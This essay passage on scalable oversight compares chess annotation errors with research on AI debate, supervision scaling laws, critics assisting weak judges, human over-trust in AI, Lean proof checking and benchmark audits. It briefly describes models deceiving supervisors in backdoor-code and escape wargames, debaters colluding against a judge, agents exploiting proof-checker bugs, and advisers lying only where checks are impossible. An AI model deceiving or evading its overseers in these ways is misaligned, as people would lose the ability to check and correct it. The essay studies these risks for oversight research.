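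*AI debate* (Willis, 2023) tested readers on two chess positions, with Willis writing the arguments for both an honest and a dishonest adviser. In the first position, the dishonest adviser recommended exchanging queens, while the honest one recommended moving Black's queen to c5 and gave a long variation in support. Three of the five readers who gave a choice picked the exchange, including the two with the highest ratings (2100 on the US scale and 1900 on Chess.com). A third reader was inclined to trust the honest adviser but became suspicious because he couldn't check the long variation. Willis admitted that the two moves were too close in strength to make a good test.

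In the second position, moving White's pawn from h2 to h3 kept White about two pawns ahead, while moving it to h4 left White about two pawns behind. One reader questioned both advisers at length and tried to trick them by announcing that he would follow neither. He then chose h4 and was 75% confident that the adviser who recommended it was honest.

That adviser had claimed that if Black answered h4 by capturing a pawn on g4, White had a combination that won material. The combination does win material, but it gives Black a winning position. The honest adviser had described the same combination after a different White move and said that Black stood slightly better. But the reader never asked him about it after h4, and the rules let the advisers answer only the reader's questions, not each other. In a proper debate, the honest adviser could have attacked the claim directly.

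But direct replies might not have been enough. After looking at the position with Stockfish, the reader said he couldn't see why Black was winning even six moves into the line. When the judge can't assess the position at the end of a line, the disagreement has only shifted to a position a few moves later.

The problem is worse when the refutation takes forty quiet moves. In the ending with two bishops against a knight, suppose one adviser calls the Kling and Horwitz position a fortress and the other claims that White wins. For most of the winning line, the first adviser can truthfully point out that Black still has his knight and seems about to rebuild his defence. A debate limited to ten moves would therefore favour the first adviser, who is wrong. If the advisers play on until White captures the knight, even a beginner can see that the defence failed, but this requires someone who knows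 how to win, and nobody did before 1983.

### How success changes with the gap in strength

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much harder supervision becomes as the supervised system gets stronger. They had language models play four games, with one model as the supervisor and another trying to defeat the supervision. From the results, each model got one rating as a supervisor and another as an opponent. The ratings work as in chess:

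chance that the supervisor succeeds = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − supervisor's rating)/400)).

The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, which they took from a public site where people compare chatbots. With these lines they estimated how often supervision would succeed if the supervised model were 400 points stronger in general ability:

| Game | What the supervisor has to do | Estimated success |
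|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one impostor in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice a hidden flaw in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

A debate judge who guessed would be right half the time, so the much higher figure for debate overstates its advantage over the others. Success rates generally fall further as the gap grows.

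The estimates also allow for supervision in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. More stages make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has a 90% chance of success, all three succeed only 73% of the time. The percentages in the table assume the best number of stages for each game. The researchers calculated them from the fitted lines and did not run such a chain.

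The individual games gave more encouraging results for debate. Stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading judges. In the code game, stronger models defeated the supervisor more often, but only because more of their hidden flaws worked. The working flaws were no harder to notice. All the models had been told to deceive, so a model with its own reasons to deceive might behave differently. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

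Chess annotations do contain errors that a weaker player can't detect, but the gap in strength only partly explains why. Alekhine was far stronger than a club player, yet a club player can verify that his note on the Spielmann game is wrong. Roycroft was a leading expert on endgames and still couldn't work out whether the knight would reach another safe corner. A model based only on ratings leaves out the length of the refutation, which mattered at least as much as the strength of the person who made the claim.

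### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the debates, a second copy of the strong model acted as a critic and said whether it agreed. Neither side had to defend an answer it considered wrong.

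The researchers needed a measure that a judge couldn't do well on by accepting everything. For correct and incorrect answers separately, they calculated

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and averaged the two results. For incorrect answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were justified, and recall is the share of the incorrect answers that the judge rejected. If 70% of the answers are correct and a judge accepts them all, it is right 70% of the time but scores only 41 out of 100 on this measure.

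| Strong model and judge | Task | Solved alone by strong model / judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (could be chance) |
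| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (could be chance) |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge got simpler instructions, so part of the gain depended on how the instructions were worded. In all three successful pairs, the critic mainly helped the judge assess wrong answers. The critic could identify a specific input on which a program failed, and the judge could check that failure.

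Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge also checked what the critic said. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. The gpt-oss judge had checked the solution itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues can't fully separate these two conditions from the models' general ability.

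Chess writers made the same mistake as the gpt-oss judge. *CHESS* repeated Keene's mistaken criticism of Hübner's 14th move, apparently taking it on trust. The corrections to Alekhine's notes fit the results from the successful pairs, because a reader could check a specific refuting move without trusting whoever sent it in.

Later replies often changed the verdict in chess but rarely did in the study's three successful pairs. In those pairs, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. In chess, readers reversed the assessment of Kasparov's main line in Mieses–Alekhine twice within nine days. In the dispute over 51...Kd4, anyone who stopped reading after Fischer's contribution would have believed that he had missed a win.

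The difference probably comes from whether an objection can be answered. A program that gives the wrong output for a valid input is wrong whatever the reply, but a refuting move in chess may itself have a refutation. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate will also help judge things like research proposals, where objections are likely to have answers too, but they haven't tested this.

### Judges who accept the answer too easily

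The judges in that study were programs. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI system was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

In the first of their two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four. Before the conversation, half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers.

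| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before consulting the model | 55% |
| After consulting it, without arguments for both sides | 69% |
| After consulting it, with arguments for both sides | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

The participants would have done at least as well by accepting everything the model said. They did show some judgment, on average multiplying the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and by 2.2 when it was wrong. But this means they usually became more confident in its wrong answers too. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, although the overall difference between the groups could have been due to chance.

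In 72 cases, a participant was right although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant got contradictory statements from the model, worked out the answer by questioning the model in different ways, or both. This questioning is an informal consistency check, and a model that gave consistent false answers would pass it.

The second experiment gave people more time and other sources. Each of 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also got GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Freelancers with the suggestions answered 73% of the questions correctly and those without them answered 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. In both groups, research made people more confident in the model's answers, even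 when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded mostly by answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. This strategy will stop helping once the model can correctly answer every question its supervisor can.

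The readers who deferred to Alekhine's notes were in much the same position as Recchia's participants. The finding about research seems to conflict with the chess record, in which people who studied the notes closely often found mistakes. Gserper had an advantage over the freelancers because his teacher had told him that the notes contained errors and he could test every line on a board. The chess record also leaves out readers who checked a false variation and were convinced by it, because they had no reason to write to a magazine.

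## Which conditions made chess verdicts checkable, and where else do they hold?

Recchia and colleagues could count their participants' mistakes because they chose questions with known answers. Chess has known answers, or something close to them, on a much larger scale. Seven conditions made this possible.

Chess verdicts were checkable partly because the rules have rarely changed. When the fifty-move rule changed, verdicts changed with it. If the rules had changed every few years, nobody could have told whether an old verdict was a mistake or had been correct under the rules of its time.

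Players also agree on the goal, which is to win or, failing that, to draw. One reader defended Alekhine's queen sacrifice against Mieses as a way of making an opponent uncertain. He was using a different standard, so no engine could have proved him wrong. If every annotator had chosen their own standard, most of the engines' corrections would have been matters of taste.

Every chess position has a true value. If it didn't, two annotators could disagree without either being wrong, and a contradiction between two engine scores wouldn't show that at least one of them was wrong.

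Tablebases give the true value of positions with few pieces. Kasparov and Regan published opposite verdicts on the queen ending in Kasparov's game against the World, and a tablebase showed which was right. Without it, both could have kept extending their analysis, as Botvinnik and Fischer did.

Engine play-outs take little effort, so Sadler and Giddins could have engines play on from a position in the 1960 match as often as they liked. Botvinnik and Tal played it once, and an annotator who has only that result to go on is tempted to praise whatever the winner did.

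One condition was that several teams built engines independently. If there had been only one engine, its mistaken evaluations would have become the next accepted verdicts, as might have happened with the Berlin endgame, which early engines underrated. The engines have been less independent since Stockfish's network learned from Leela's scores.

Nobody trained these engines to mislead their users. Stockfish's error rate in endings covered by tablebases is a rough guide to its reliability elsewhere, but only because its errors don't depend on whether someone can check them. A hostile adviser could answer accurately when a tablebase could expose a lie, and lie in other positions.

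### Mathematics

Mathematical proofs can meet most of these conditions. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer does the checking. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It is the claim that

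if ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is ½.

The proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody could check it by reading it. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct. Their statement answers four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had written nine days before:

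1. **Is the statement the right one?** The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted the wording. Alpöge could not adjust it to suit his proof.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same output file.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
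4. **Is the proof valid?** Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

Checking the proof took little effort compared with finding it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker took 28 minutes with 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took a little over three minutes with 64. An older version of con-leche gave no verdict because it didn't support one construction in the proof. Sutherland recorded this separately from a rejection, and the newer version accepted the proof.

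Several checkers are necessary because any one may contain a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but he wrote the checker con-leche partly in response. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

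With these safeguards, mathematicians don't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. A player who can't reproduce an engine's search has to rely on the engine, but a formal proof contains every step. A simple program can therefore check the work of a far more capable one, even if that system would otherwise cheat. This is mathematics' one advantage over chess, where only the tables come close to allowing such a check.

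But checking a proof doesn't explain it. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), a German report published two days after the release, says that nobody had yet understood the proof. Like Berliner and Day with Thompson's table, mathematicians were certain of the verdict but didn't know the ideas behind it.

People also still have to read the statement of the theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

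for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes this version false. Nobody could prove it, which would at least reveal the mistake. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom recently formalised, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most irregular groups.

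### The three withdrawn manuscripts

The month before, on 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model before they had undergone this kind of checking, and reported progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because a single sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

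None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议*, 2026).

These mistakes were found within a day, while Kling and Horwitz's lasted 132 years. But three out of 722 counts only the errors found that quickly, so it isn't an error rate, and more than half of the manuscripts had no formal proof attached. An error that goes unnoticed for longer can also spread to more than two papers if other people build on the result.

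Lean code that accompanies a paper doesn't always verify the paper's main result either. Buzzard counted about 38 cases, out of 290 theorems with code, in which the code doesn't even state that result. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" could have assumed the conjecture had been checked. Buzzard expected the remaining tests to succeed, but as of November nobody had run them systematically.

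### Physics, and answer keys with mistakes in them

Most fields have no proof checker, and researchers grade an AI system by comparing its answers with those of experts. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked physicists for 50 unpublished problems from current research. Each problem had a definite answer, usually a number that nobody could guess, and a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under three dollars each.

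Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the physicists who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the physicists corrected these, Astra's answer turned out to be right in every case.

The only problem it failed asked for an equation for a given curve. Chandra and colleagues admit that the intended solution involves some play on the wording. Two other questions left a convention open, so the answer key had to accept more than one answer. Unlike chess, these three questions had no fully agreed goal, because they didn't settle what counted as a correct answer.

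An answer key with errors does more than lower everybody's score. Let a be the share of problems that a system answers correctly and e the share where the key is wrong. If the system is equally accurate on both kinds of problem and never makes the same mistake as the experts, then

apparent score = a × (1 − e).

If a tenth of the experts' answer key is wrong, a system that is right 98% of the time scores only 88%. A system that made exactly the same mistakes as the experts would score 100%. Riis saw this problem in ranking the champions with Crafty.

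The better the system, the more often the key is to blame for a disagreement. Suppose that 5% of the key is wrong:

| System is right | Answers that differ from the key | Of these, key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 43% | 12% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 34% |
| 98% | 6.9% | 72% |

A grader who marks a system wrong whenever it disagrees with the answer key will rarely be unfair to a mediocre system. If the system is right 98% of the time, most of those marks will be mistaken, even with the same key.

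Physics benchmarks may already have reached this stage. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six of them. On the three drawn from public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed four to the model and the other 148 to problems with the question, the reference answer or the grading program. One program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it. On CMT-Benchmark, which has 50 questions on condensed matter theory, the physicists repaired 29 questions and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61% to 87%.

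On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists in these audits reviewed only questions where every attempt by the model had been marked wrong, so they could find right answers that had received no credit but not wrong answers that matched a wrong key. Such matches should be rare when the answer is an unguessable number and the expert and the model worked independently. But some of the physicists who contributed to TheoPhysEval had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so even there the experts and the model were not fully independent.

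### Diagnosis

That blind spot matters more in medicine, because a diagnosis often has only a few possible answers and two readers can easily make the same mistake. Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, tested commercial software on 848 stomach biopsies from three health boards in Wales. Pathologists first wrote their reports without the software, which then analyzed the same slides. Where its results differed from the reports, at least two expert pathologists discussed the case and agreed on a final diagnosis.

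They confirmed eight abnormalities that the original reports had missed. Seven were patches of intestinal metaplasia, a change in the stomach lining that can precede cancer. The eighth was a cancer that a pathologist had diagnosed as a benign ulcer. Further staining confirmed the cancer, and the patient went straight to cancer care. The software did for these patients what Rybka did for Alekhine's readers.

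The study is weaker as a measurement of the software's accuracy. It reports that the software found all 40 cancers, but Aslam and colleagues didn't recheck the diagnosis when the software and the original report agreed. A cancer that both missed would have been recorded as a healthy stomach. With two such cases, the software would have found 40 of 42 cancers, or 95%, and the published figures couldn't reveal the misses. The experts who reviewed the disagreements also knew what the software had flagged, which may have influenced them, and several authors work for the company that makes the software.

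Statisticians have known about the first problem for decades. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommended retesting at least some of the cases in which both methods agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, also advises against rechecking only the disagreements, because that biases the estimates. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a 2026 evaluation of a test for respiratory infections, is a more careful example. A third test agreed with the new one in 55 of 86 disagreements. The researchers reported this but changed none of the original results, since the third test could be wrong too.

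Reviewers can also work without seeing the answers in dispute. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, which examined a benchmark on calculating medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had helped to produce the benchmark's answer key, so the key was not purely the work of experts. An AI pipeline recalculated the scores, and physicians then worked out 50 disputed ones themselves without seeing either the old or the new answers. They agreed with the old answers 20% of the time and the new ones 74%, so by their reckoning the new answers were much better but still wrong for about a quarter of the disputed scores.

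Later evidence doesn't always settle a disagreement between reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence for Tumor Tissue Detection in Stomach Cancer* followed up 11 patients whose biopsies had received conflicting diagnoses. Seven of them later had the tissue removed, and in five the findings supported the expert panel. In the other two, the removed tissue showed a milder abnormality than the panel had seen. The panel may still have been right, because the biopsy itself could have taken out all of the worst tissue. Chess analysts avoid this problem because they can set up the same position again after trying a move.

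Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. The outcome of a forecast for 2050 won't be known for decades, and until then people can do little more than look for contradictions, as Fluri and colleagues did with GPT-4's probabilities.

| Condition | Proofs in Lean | Physics calculations | Stomach biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Yes | Mostly; conventions can be unclear | Categories leave room for judgment |
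| Agreed goal | Yes, once experts have vetted the statement | Yes, if the question is complete | People must weigh missed cancers against false alarms |
| A true value | For anything proved or refuted | For well-posed problems | Usually, though grades of disease shade into each other |
| Exact answers for some cases | Every finished proof | No; expert solutions contain errors | Rarely; even surgery can leave doubt |
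| Cheap repetition | Minutes of computing | A few dollars per problem | No |
| Independent checkers | Several | Experts and AI agents, not always separate | Pathologists, who may know the software's finding |
| No motive to mislead | Hardly matters | Assumed | Assumed for the software; its maker has a commercial interest |

### Is chess too clean a case?

A sceptic can point out that even physics, which did fairly well on this list, did so for only one part of the work. Chandra and colleagues note that calculations with verifiable answers come late in research. Before that, somebody has to construct a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something one can calculate. Chandra and colleagues found current agents poor at choosing interesting problems, and those choices can't be checked against a known answer. People who supervise advanced AI will often have to judge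 plans and priorities of this sort, with no table to consult and no way to play them out. They may also face a system with reasons to deceive them, which chess players never did. On this view, the chess record mostly shows that checking is easy when the checker can look up the truth, and someone who learned to check in chess might trust a confident second opinion far too readily elsewhere.

We can measure how well a checking method works only where the right answers are known, which is why engineers test instruments on known quantities. Nobody knows how many cancers the Welsh pathologists and the software both missed. A researcher could run the same procedure on chess endings, with a weak engine in place of the pathologist and a stronger one in place of the software, and re-examine only the positions where they disagreed. The researcher could then look up the remaining positions in a tablebase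 and count the mistakes both engines made.

The list is also useful because people can sometimes supply a missing condition. Lean's users deliberately settled the statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anybody had proved it and wrote independent checkers before they needed them. Medical researchers can't make biopsies repeatable, but they can hide the software's verdict from reviewers and retest some of the agreed cases.

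Readers and engines eventually corrected Alekhine's notes, but this is weak evidence that anyone could correct a superhuman system's advice on, say, economic policy. The failures are more informative. Readers of the classic chess books had fixed rules, an agreed goal and a board on which to try every move, yet many accepted false claims because the author was famous or because several books agreed. Reputation and repetition are probably no safer as guides in fields where claims are harder to check.
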